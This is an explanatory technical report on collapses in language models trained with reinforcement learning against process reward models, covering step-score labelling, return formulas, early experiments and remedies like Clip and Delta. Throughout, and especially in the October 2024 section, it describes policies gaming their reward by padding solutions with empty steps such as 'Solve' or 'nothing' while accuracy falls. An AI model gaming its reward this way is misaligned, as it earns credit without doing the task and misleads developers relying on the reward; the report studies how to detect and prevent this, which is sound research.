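# Training collapses in language models optimized against process reward models

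## How step scores are used in training, and what counts as a collapse

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that grades another language model's reasoning one step at a time. It takes a problem, usually in mathematics, and the solution steps so far, and returns a score for the latest step. Developers can use these scores to select the highest-scoring of many finished solutions, or to train the model that writes the solutions, through reinforcement learning, to write steps that score higher. A recurring failure in this kind of training is that the scores keep rising while the share of correct final answers stalls or falls, in some runs to well below where the model began.

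Step scores are appealing because the simplest alternative, an answer reward, has two weaknesses. A solution earns this reward only if its final answer matches the reference answer. The reward arrives once, at the end of what may be dozens of steps, and does not show where a failed solution went wrong. A solution also earns the full reward when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, argued that step-level feedback helps with both problems, since it locates the error and rewards reasoning that people endorse. However, the grader that assigns step scores makes errors of its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a PRM as a learned verifier, which can be gamed in a way that a programmed check of the answer cannot.

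### Steps and their scores

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and this output has no built-in marker for where a reasoning step ends, so developers have to choose a convention. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. Other projects have the model open each step with a label such as "Step 3:" or mark steps with a special token, or they split the text with a rule-based parser. Under most of these conventions, the model that writes the solution also decides where each step ends, so it can divide the same argument into more or fewer steps.

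The PRM scores each step after its last token. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score is the probability that the PRM assigns to a token meaning "no error". *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a Hungarian national exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and one solution gave the sum of its first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d, where d is the common difference. The PRM scored the opening step at 0.99, this step at 0.53, and later steps that built on it at 0.38. A reward model that scored only whole solutions gave this wrong solution a higher score than one with the right answer, 0.84 to 0.73.

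Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number, generally their product or their minimum. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which, if the scores are taken at face value, is the probability that every step is correct. Using the minimum worked almost as well, picking a correct solution for 77.6 percent of test problems, compared with 78.2 percent for the product. Under either rule, an extra step can never raise a solution's score. The usual formula for training instead adds the step scores, so an extra step with a positive score raises the total. For example, going from ten steps to twenty, each scored 0.95, lowers the product from 0.60 to 0.36 but raises the sum from 9.5 to 19.

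### What a step label records

A PRM learns its scores from labelled steps, and the labels can come from people. Lightman and colleagues released the best-known human-labelled collection, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and made progress towards the solution. They marked it neutral if it met every condition except progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the collection, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

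The instructions distinguished useful steps from merely acceptable ones, but Lightman and colleagues dropped this distinction when they turned labels into scores. They counted neutral steps as positive because that ranked solutions slightly better. There was already a hint from an early phase of the project that the distinction might matter. In that phase, labellers judged several candidate steps at a time, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress".

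Idle steps are also treated leniently under other labelling schemes. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked only for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that puts the right answer out of reach unless revised, and they counted every step before it as correct. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) does have a middle category, "OK", for steps that are accurate but redundant, with "Good job!" as an example.

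Human labels are expensive, and Wang and colleagues found a way to do without them. They took a partial solution, ending in the step they wanted to label, and had a second model, the completer, finish it eight times. They then checked the eight final answers against the reference. This allows two kinds of label:

- hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, otherwise 0
- soft label = the fraction of completions that reach the right answer

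They trained their PRM on hard labels. The method gave them labelled steps for about 170,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 from MATH, a harder benchmark. On 160 steps that they also labelled by hand, the hard labels were right 86 percent of the time with four completions from a strong completer. More completions made the labels less accurate, apparently because the completer had more chances to reach the right answer from a flawed step. If the completer recovers from a particular error one time in ten, the flawed step will be labelled good about 34 percent of the time with four attempts and about 57 percent with eight.

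Human labels record whether a step is correct, while these automatic labels record whether the completer can still reach the right answer after it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls these two properties correctness and value, and points out that a logically correct step need not make a right answer more likely. For example, a true identity that leads to a dead end is correct but has little value. A step with an arithmetic error is incorrect, but its hard label is 1 if the completer corrects the error.

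A step that restates the problem scores well under both kinds of label, because it is true and leaves the answer as reachable as before. Neither label measures whether the solution needed the step, and many training failures start from this omission.

### One training update

The model under training is called the policy. A run consists of many updates, also called training steps, which are different from the steps of a solution. For each update, the policy first writes several complete responses, or rollouts, to each question in a batch. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used 1,024 questions with eight rollouts each for their smaller models, or 8,192 rollouts per batch. The PRM then scores every step of every rollout, and a program checks the final answers.

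Next, the training code combines these numbers into a return, the total reward that it credits to a response. For a response s with K steps to a question q, a general form is:

**return = α · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + λ · (answer reward) − β · log[ π(s|q) / π_ref(s|q) ]**

Here r₁ to r_K are the step scores, and the answer reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The last term, the KL penalty, compares the response's probability under the current policy π with its probability under a reference model π_ref, usually the model from which training started. The penalty grows as the policy drifts towards responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The developer chooses the weights α, λ and β, and setting λ to zero leaves the PRM as the only source of reward. Gao and colleagues used weights of 1 for the step scores, 5 for the answer reward and 0.1 for the KL penalty.

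With those weights, and ignoring the KL penalty, a wrong solution with fifteen steps that score 0.9 each has a higher return (13.5) than a correct solution with six steps that score 0.95 each (10.7). Gao and colleagues saw this problem in practice in October 2024, when they found that their policy had learned to pad its solutions with empty steps.

The training code usually credits each step of a response with its own score plus the scores of the steps that follow it, which can be called summed credit. Minimum credit, which another team tried in April 2025, uses only the lowest score, so extra steps add no credit.

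A return means little by itself, because almost any response to an easy question gets a high one. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a response or step did than some baseline. The two algorithms that recur in this literature differ mainly in how they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the return from each point in a response, and the advantage is roughly the actual return minus that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same question instead of training a second network. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. When the rewards are step scores, GRPO can normalize them across the whole group and give each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards.

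The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Both algorithms limit how far one batch can move the policy. The updated policy generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of updates. The procedure does not distinguish scores that reflect sound mathematics from scores that the PRM assigned by mistake.

### Why ranking is the easier test

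Much of the early confidence in PRMs came from using them to rank solutions. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and their PRM picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of the problems. This beat both majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, and a reward model trained on final answers alone. But they kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and chose to leave reinforcement learning for later work, so their result concerns solutions from a model that had never been trained on the PRM's rewards.

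Ranking puts some pressure on a reward model, because a large enough search for high-scoring candidates will turn up wrong solutions that the model has overrated along with the good ones. Wang and colleagues saw this with 7-billion-parameter reward models: accuracy tended to fall as the number of candidates grew towards 256. Accuracy rose with 70-billion-parameter reward models. Lightman and colleagues' PRM held up well under more sampling, though they also published wrong solutions that it had missed. One counts five ways to swap balls of the same colour when there are ten.

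Still, ranking does not change how likely the model is to generate each solution. If one solution in a million contains a kind of text that the PRM badly overrates, a search through 1,860 candidates will almost never find it. Training can make such text more common. Once it appears in a batch and receives a high return, the update makes similar text more likely, so the next batch may contain more of it, which also receives high returns. The PRM ends up grading text unlike anything in its training data.

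Reward models can become less accurate on unfamiliar text. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing some of the words in the responses with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 percent. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against their PRM and then used the same PRM to rank the new policy's solutions. On 500 MATH problems, the PRM had beaten majority voting by 37.3 percent to 35.1 before training, but afterwards it lost by 41.1 to 42.3. They suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. On GSM8K the PRM stayed ahead of majority voting, although its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. The policy's accuracy had improved in training, so the test is weak evidence of what happens to a PRM once a policy has badly deteriorated.

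Liu and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that PRMs often beat reward models that score whole answers at selecting among solutions, but that their value in reinforcement learning is still disputed. A reward model's accuracy at judging responses also does not reliably predict how good a policy it will train. They leave open whether the problem lies in PRMs themselves or in how people have used them.

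### Divergence, onset and collapse

Papers describe failed runs in loose and varying terms. This report uses "divergence" to mean that the PRM reward rises while final-answer accuracy stays flat or falls. Divergence is the usual symptom of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task it stands for. But divergence doesn't prove reward hacking, because accuracy may also go flat when the policy has run out of problems it can learn to solve.

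Onset is the first reported point of divergence. Papers usually give it in training steps, which are poor for comparing runs because batch sizes vary so much. After 25 updates, a run with Gao and colleagues' smaller batch size has sampled 204,800 rollouts, while a run with batches of 512 rollouts has sampled 12,800. Where a paper gives the batch size, counting rollouts as well allows a better comparison. The precision of an onset also depends on how often the researchers evaluated the model. If they measured accuracy every fifty updates, divergence may have begun dozens of updates before an evaluation could detect it.

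A collapse is a large fall in accuracy, usually to below the starting model's level, from which the run does not recover. It is more drastic than divergence, which can continue for a long time without a collapse.

To tell these states apart, a reader needs curves of the PRM reward, accuracy, and response length or number of steps over the course of training. Without the reward curve, a reader can't rule out that a fall in accuracy is ordinary instability, caused for example by too high a learning rate. The accuracy curve is needed because a hacked run looks successful if judged by reward alone. Length or step count gives a first clue to what the policy has learned to do. Whether it rises or falls matters, because Liu and colleagues cite some policies that hacked their rewards by adding many correct but unnecessary steps and others that did it by writing extremely few.

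Many papers instead print a table with one accuracy figure per method, which may come from the best checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that scored highest. Such a table could conceal a large drop in accuracy like the one in Gao and colleagues' results. Their starting model solved 24.90 percent of MATH test problems, and training on the answer reward alone raised this to 30.58 percent. In another run, they added step scores normalized to a standard scale. Accuracy was 29.66 percent after the second pass through the training questions but 12.36 percent after the fifth, about half the starting model's accuracy.

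Gao and colleagues reported both figures and said that the run had degraded. If they had reported only the earlier one, the method would have looked respectable, at nearly five points above the starting model and within a point of training with the answer reward. On their other measure, which samples responses at random instead of always taking the most likely token, it would have scored slightly higher than the answer reward, at 27.14 percent to 27.05. The improvement at the earlier checkpoint was real, and a developer with reference answers can stop there and keep it. Without reference answers, the developer has only the PRM reward to go by, and it is still rising in a run that has diverged.

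## 2022 to early 2024: the first runs, in which step scores seemed to help

Between November 2022 and February 2024, three projects trained language models on step scores. All three reported higher accuracy, and none reported a collapse. Some researchers also expected this kind of reward to be harder to abuse. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argued that training a model on results gives it an incentive to tamper with how people measure those results. For example, an assistant trained to maximize overall user satisfaction might nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, the model gets no reward for the changes a nudge causes later. But this argument depends on the judge being competent, which is a risky assumption when the judge is a PRM.

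### Picking the best next step

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the solutions included in GSM8K, a dataset of word problems. They then asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in solutions the model had written. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. PRM800K, released a few months later, had about 80 times as many step labels.

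With so little data, they started their PRM from the weights of an outcome reward model. An outcome reward model is a trained grader, unlike the answer reward, and its training labels record whether whole solutions reached the right answer.

The training method, expert iteration, alternates between searching for good solutions and fine-tuning the policy on them. During the search, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one the PRM scored highest, until it reached an answer or had written fifteen steps. Over five rounds, accuracy with greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most likely token, rose from 58.9 to 65.6 percent.

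The outcome reward model did better on this measure, at 68.8 percent, and fine-tuning on solutions with correct answers gave 65.0. With majority voting over 96 samples, the two reward models were nearly equal (82.4 percent for the PRM and 82.2 for the outcome model), ahead of the answer check at 79.8. Uesato and colleagues explained the similarity by pointing out that the outcome model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. The model had apparently learned to check the reasoning, perhaps because that was easier than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics.

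They also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake. The rate was 11.4 percent for the fine-tuned model with majority voting, and 3.5 percent when the PRM ranked its solutions. When the model was also trained on the PRM, the rate was 3.8 percent. These estimates are noisy, but the improvement seems to have come from ranking, with no visible contribution from training on the PRM.

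This procedure also gave no extra reward for padding a solution with more steps, because it used the PRM to compare alternative next steps and never added up their scores. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original fine-tuned model, which kept drift from accumulating in the weights. Because Uesato and colleagues reported the best of the five rounds, chosen by test error, their results would not show a decline in the later rounds.

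### A reward after every step

Wang and colleagues, whose automatic labelling method made large PRM datasets practical to build, moved closer to the setup that later failed. In December 2023 they used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on questions from MetaMath, an augmented set of mathematics problems. The policy received the PRM's score at the end of each step, and they describe no answer reward. With PPO's usual way of computing returns, this is summed credit, and the PRM is the only source of reward apart from the KL penalty.

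Accuracy rose for both models on both benchmarks. The table compares the models' greedy accuracy, in percent, with Uesato and colleagues' results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on solutions with correct answers. Uesato and colleagues did this over repeated rounds, while Wang and colleagues did it once, with eight samples per question.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Outcome reward model | PRM | Correct answers only |
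|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, GSM8K | 58.9 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 68.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 19.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 | 79.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 | 29.9 |

In Wang and colleagues' four comparisons, the PRM beat the outcome reward model by 0.8 to 2.4 points, which is decent evidence that step scores were the better of the two learned rewards. But they did not run PPO with a reward based on the final answer, although they had the reference answers. A single round of fine-tuning on correct solutions is a much weaker use of those answers, so the results can't show whether the PRM added anything beyond a plain answer check.

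### Scores measured against the group

Wang had done this work as an intern at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and the company used the idea in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. In DeepSeek's version, GRPO normalized the raw step scores by comparing each one with the average for its group.

Suppose the scores in a group average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step that scores 0.75 then contributes −0.5, instead of the 0.75 it would add under plain summed credit. An extra step raises the advantage only if it scores above the group's average. This removes part of the incentive to pad, but padding still raises the advantage when the PRM scores filler higher than the actual mathematics. Ten idle steps that score 0.9 each, for example, add 10.

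DeepSeek used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to compare this method with outcome supervision, in which a reward model gives each response one score. Process supervision scored higher on two benchmarks. Both forms of supervision beat an online method that fine-tunes on the policy's correct solutions without penalizing wrong ones. DeepSeek published the comparison as accuracy curves and did not state the margin. The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, GRPO with the answer reward.

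The headline result comes from a different model, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-RL, which went from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH after training on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses sampled for each. DeepSeek's account of the run does not specify whether it used process or outcome supervision. The reward model's training data followed Wang and colleagues' method, which would fit a process reward model, but *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the run as using an outcome reward model. Only the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison clearly supports process supervision.

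DeepSeek also tried updating the reward model as the policy improved. It trained the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10 percent older data. It then made the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty and continued training. Two rounds improved the 7-billion-parameter model, with most of the gain in the first.

### Two early warnings

A less encouraging result had appeared in November 2023, a month before Wang and colleagues' paper. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train OPT-1.3B, a small and fairly weak model, against a 300-million-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K. They combined the step scores into one reward at the end of each response, trying the average, product, maximum and minimum.

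Accuracy on MATH fell below the starting model's level with all four ways of combining step scores. On GSM8K, it rose with the maximum and the product, by up to a third in relative terms, and fell with the average and the minimum. With a grader trained to give each whole solution a single score, accuracy rose by about 18 percent in relative terms on MATH and fell on GSM8K.

This is the earliest of these results in which training on a real PRM made a model worse, but it is hard to interpret. The model solved so few problems that small changes look large. In side experiments with only one of the two question sets, it scored between 0.5 and 2.6 percent. Pan and colleagues tested on only about 500 MATH questions, after removing those that overlapped with PRM800K. They reported final accuracies without reward curves, so we can't tell whether the policy was exploiting the PRM. They suspected that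 the PRM was too small to handle the harder problems. Ordinary instability could also be the cause, since their policy learning rate was a thousand times the one Wang and colleagues used for Mistral-7B. Padding can't explain the whole result, because extra steps never raise a product or minimum of step scores.

The other warning is better known, but later work has misdescribed it. Gao and colleagues cite *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that PPO with a reward model led to "performance degeneration", but Havrilla and colleagues used an outcome reward model, and their results show no such decline. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with the reward model scoring either the whole solution or every step. The step-scoring version is used like a PRM, estimating after each step whether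 the solution will end in the right answer, but its training labels came only from final answers.

Havrilla and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that solved 41 percent of GSM8K problems. PPO raised this to 44 percent with the answer reward and to 46 percent with either variant of the reward model. All three methods raised the larger model from 48 to 51 percent. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the reward model sped up learning at first but led to slightly lower final accuracy on GSM8K than the answer reward. The smaller model rose from 5 percent to 29 percent with the reward model and to 32 percent with the answer reward. Havrilla and colleagues contrast the reward-model runs with ones "using only ground truth rewards", which suggests that the reward model supplemented the answer check rather than replacing it.

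When tuning PPO, they found that without a KL penalty of about 0.05, their models underwent "model collapse" after more than a hundred gradient updates. They attributed this to the unnatural text of the task, which mixes broken sentences with tagged calculations, and did not connect it to the reward model. The paper therefore provides no evidence about whether a policy can exploit a PRM, though it does suggest that learned rewards may add little when a program can check the answer.

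### Why no collapse showed

Some runs may have deteriorated without the published figures showing it. Havrilla and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, and Wang and colleagues printed one accuracy figure per method, with no training curve or response lengths. Lengths would have been informative because *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists overly short steps and meaningless repetition among the common signs of reward hacking. DeepSeek's accuracy curves are the best evidence against a hidden collapse, at least for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and for as long as that run lasted.

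The KL penalty probably helped protect the early runs, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues and DeepSeek both set its weight at 0.04, and Gao and colleagues' runs later degraded even with a weight of 0.1. These weights are not strictly comparable, because their effect depends on the size of the rewards and DeepSeek applied the penalty separately from the reward. Still, nothing suggests that the penalty was unusually strong in the early runs.

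These early runs may not have moved the policy very far. Wang and colleagues' learning rate for Mistral-7B was a tenth of the rate in Gao and colleagues' smaller runs, and it shrank further during training. Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs from fine-tuned models peaked after about 60,000 rollouts, which is roughly seven batches at Gao and colleagues' smaller batch size. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that their models barely explored beyond solutions that fine-tuning had already made available. Similarly, DeepSeek found that training its 7-billion-parameter model made correct answers more common among the samples but did not increase the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

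If training mostly made the policies more likely to pick solutions they could already write, they would seldom have produced text unfamiliar to the PRM. This explanation is an inference, since none of these papers tested whether longer or more aggressive training would have broken the same setup. But it fits the evidence better than length limits do. Wang and colleagues capped sequences at 512 tokens and DeepSeek at 1,024, and even 512 tokens leaves room for dozens of ten-token filler steps.

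Normalization applies only to DeepSeek's runs, and it seems to delay degradation at best, since Gao and colleagues' run with normalized step scores eventually degraded. Updating the reward model can't explain the process-supervision result, because DeepSeek presents the updating as a separate experiment on the larger model. Updating might also do little against padding. Wang and colleagues' labelling method tends to give idle steps good labels, so fresh labels on padded solutions could train the PRM to score padding highly.

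*DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that rewards can be unreliable. It cites an estimate that about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K were wrong, and it calls for training algorithms that tolerate noisy rewards. It also lists better PRMs as one of three priorities for work on reward models, though DeepSeek had largely given up on them by January 2025.

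## October 2024: models padded their solutions with empty steps

The first collapse that researchers documented in detail came in October 2024. Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company OpenPsi tested whether a learned reward model improves training when a program can already check the answers. They kept the answer reward in every run and added other rewards to it. Wang and colleagues had trained on step scores without an answer reward and seen accuracy rise. When Gao and colleagues added step scores to the answer reward, accuracy fell by more than half, even though the policy still earned five points for every correct answer.

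The group used PPO to train the policy, a small general-purpose model called Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on questions from the MathInstruct collection. The PRM started from the same model. To create its training data, a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote sixteen solutions to each question and then gave their steps hard labels using Wang and colleagues' method. Each batch had 8,192 rollouts. The weights were 1 for step scores, 5 for the answer reward and 0.1 for the KL penalty. Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the questions.

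### Less than half the accuracy after one epoch

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, in percent. Every trained model received the answer reward plus whatever the row names.

| Added to the answer reward | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Nothing | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
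| Normalized step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalized step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

With raw step scores, greedy accuracy was 11.16 percent after one epoch. Gao and colleagues reported early results for the two failing runs because accuracy deteriorated badly later, so it probably fell below 11.16 percent. The decline began during the first epoch, but the exact point is unknown because evaluations were one epoch apart. Normalizing the scores, as DeepSeek had done, delayed the decline until the third epoch.

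The outcome reward model was also a learned grader built on the same small model, but it scored each solution once, at the end, and made almost no difference to accuracy. A learned reward was therefore not enough to break training in this setup. Training broke when the policy could collect the reward again for every step it wrote.

Greedy accuracy also fell further than accuracy under random sampling. The starting model did much better when it always took its most likely token than when it sampled randomly, but the model trained on raw step scores did worse. Padding may have become that model's most likely output, so that it could reach a real solution only when sampling picked a less likely token.

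### "Step nothing"

Responses grew much longer during the run, and the number of steps rose sharply. Many of the new steps were short and added nothing to the solution. Later, the policy wrote steps that were just a single word or an emoji.

Gao and colleagues published one such response, to a question asking for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. (Odd-numbered terms are n² and even-numbered terms are n² − 1, so the answer is 99.) The response opens with five steps that read like headings: "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". None contains any mathematics, yet the PRM scored each between 0.93 and 0.98. Together they earned 4.78 points, nearly as much as a correct answer. The response ends with an emoji, "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13.

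The return for the whole response was 146.42. A return that high would take at least 142 steps, even if every step scored a perfect 1 and the final answer was right. The answer reward could account for at most about 3 percent of the return.

The PRM had overrated the opening headings, but it gave the closing steps low scores. Read as a probability, a score of 0.12 means the PRM rated the step as very likely bad. But training adds up the scores, so even that step slightly increases the total reward. At an average of 0.15 per step, 34 filler steps add more reward than a correct answer, and at 0.12 it takes 42. As long as every score is positive, each extra step raises the return of any response, right or wrong, so the policy always gains more by continuing than by stopping.

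The KL penalty discourages padding, but not enough to prevent it. With a weight of 0.1, an extra step raises the net reward if its score is more than a tenth of the log-ratio between its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. A heading scored 0.95 does this unless the policy is more than about 13,000 times as likely as the reference model to write it. For a filler step scored 0.12, the limit is a ratio of about 3.3. Filler can still stay under this lower limit because language models tend to continue patterns. After fifty filler steps, the reference model probably also gives another one a high probability, so the penalty for writing it is small.

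This arithmetic explains the padding better than the lost accuracy, since a policy could solve the problem first and pad afterwards. Gao and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the causes. One likely factor is that PRMs of this type tend to give low scores to steps that build on an error, which a real calculation can contain and a step like "Solve" cannot. The size of the returns probably mattered too, because when length can push a return past 100, five points for a correct answer do little to separate good rollouts from bad ones.

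### Padding correct solutions by hand

Gao and colleagues padded finished solutions by hand to check that the reward itself favoured padding. One problem concerned a boy who keeps at least half of his 220 baseball cards and divides the rest equally among five brothers. They padded its solution in three ways: with nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end", with repeats of a middle step, and with repeats of the closing sentence that states the answer. They then compared each padded version's return with the original's.

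When step rewards were simply summed, adding nonsense steps or repeating middle steps greatly increased the return. The padding added nothing to the mathematics, so the gain came entirely from how the reward counted steps. A developer could use a test like this to find the same weakness in a PRM before any training run.

The group tried two common defences against overlong responses on the same examples. A length penalty subtracts something for each step:

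**reward for step k = r_k − k · c**

Here r_k is the PRM's score for step k and c is a constant. The paper's text describes a constant penalty per step, but in this formula the penalty grows with the step's position. Either way, an extra step raises the return whenever its score is higher than its penalty. If c were 0.02, a step scored 0.9 would raise the return at any position before the 45th. A larger c would stop padding sooner, but it would also penalize the long solutions that some problems need.

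Length normalization divides each score by K, the number of steps, so the return becomes the average score:

**reward for step k = r_k / K**

This caps the return, but padding can still raise the average if the PRM scores it above the average of the other steps. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average of 0.8. Adding twelve repeats of a closing sentence that scores 0.95 would raise the average to 0.92. In the tests, repeating the closing sentence enough times raised the solution's score above the original's under both length normalization and the length penalty. The length penalty also failed when the padding was nonsense steps or repeated middle steps.

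### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies of their own. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and then replaces any positive result with zero:

**reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0)**

No step can now receive a positive reward. If η is 0.5, a heading scored 0.98 receives 0, so high-scoring padding neither raises nor lowers the return. The step "nothing", scored 0.13, receives −0.37, and a hundred steps like it would lower the return by 37 points instead of raising it by 13.

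The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the PRM because the answer reward already covers it:

- steps 1 to K − 2: r_k − r_(k+1)
- step K − 1: r_(K−1)
- step K: 0

When these rewards are added up, every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first survives:

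**(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁**

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.6 become rewards of 0.1, −0.15, 0.25, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9. A two-hundred-step solution with the same first score would also total 0.9. Since no score exceeds 1, a wrong solution can earn at most 1 point, while a correct one earns at least 5.

The same cancellation applies from any later step, so training credits step k with a return of r_k plus the answer reward, regardless of how the PRM scores the steps after it. A filler step scored 0.13 therefore compares badly with a real step scored 0.95, because the scores of later steps cannot make up the difference.

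Both remedies prevented the collapse over all five epochs. Greedy accuracy ended slightly lower with Clip alone than with the answer reward alone, and slightly higher with Delta alone. Clip and Delta together reached 31.44 percent, 0.86 points more than the answer reward alone, or 43 more of the 5,000 test problems. Each method has a single reported figure, with no repeated runs. On five other models, adding the treated step scores changed greedy accuracy by between -0.42 and +0.68 points. Under random sampling, all six models improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

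The evidence that Clip and Delta stop this collapse is much stronger than the evidence that step scores are worth using alongside an answer check. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Singh, Chen and colleagues scored steps without a PRM by having the policy finish each partial solution several times during training. After equal numbers of updates, this beat the answer reward by 1.5 points in one comparison. But the extra attempts used 91 percent of all generated tokens, and with equal token budgets the step reward ended 14.3 points behind. A trained PRM takes less compute to run, although someone has to pay for its labels first.

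The evidence for the collapse is also narrow. One research group, Gao and colleagues, reported it for a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a PRM of the same size. For their largest models, which had 7 billion parameters, they reported results only for the answer reward and the combined remedy. They suggested that stronger reward models might bring larger benefits.

A second group has since seen similar behaviour in a larger model trained without an answer reward. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against two kinds of step grader, with 256 rollouts per batch. The rewards climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and highly repetitive. The model trained with the ordinary PRM is still listed at 71.6 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, presumably from a checkpoint before the worst of the decline.

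### Step rewards that cancel out

Delta resembles a much older idea from reinforcement learning. Adding a helper reward to the one that matters is called reward shaping, and its dangers are familiar. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), for example, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay their end. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged:

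**bonus = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)**

Here, a state is the question plus the steps written so far. The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to a state, and γ is a discount on future rewards, usually 1 for language models. When γ is 1, the bonuses cancel as Delta's do, and their sum is the final potential minus the starting potential. If the final potential is fixed at zero, the sum is the same for every response to a question, so the bonuses can't change how the responses rank.

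Delta doesn't quite have this property, because its total is the score of the first step, which the policy writes. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences in about 84,000 existing responses to 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM dataset. They scored each line of reasoning by its label, 1 or −1, and gave a correct answer one point. For each question, they looked for the response with the highest total.

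With the raw labels, only 7.4 percent of all responses were correct and had the highest total for their question, while 44.8 percent were correct but did not. Many of those may have scored below a longer correct response. The 3.2 percent that were wrong but had the highest total are a clearer sign of trouble. With Delta, almost every correct response had the highest total, but so did wrong responses making up 13.5 percent of all responses. Delta allows only a few different totals here and so produces many ties, which may explain some of this increase in top-scoring wrong responses.

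The weights also matter. In this test, a wrong response with a good first line scores 1 point, while a correct response with a bad first line scores 0. With the weights Gao and colleagues used, no wrong response could outscore a correct one. Their policy could still gain by accepting a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a higher-scoring opening, but only within narrow limits.

Forbes and colleagues tested two alternatives, and neither ranked any wrong response highest. The simpler one subtracts a response's average step score from each of its step scores, so the step rewards add up to zero regardless of the response's length. The other adjusts the step rewards when they would change which response is best, lowering them for wrong responses and raising them for correct ones. They tested both methods on a fixed set of responses and did not train a policy with either.

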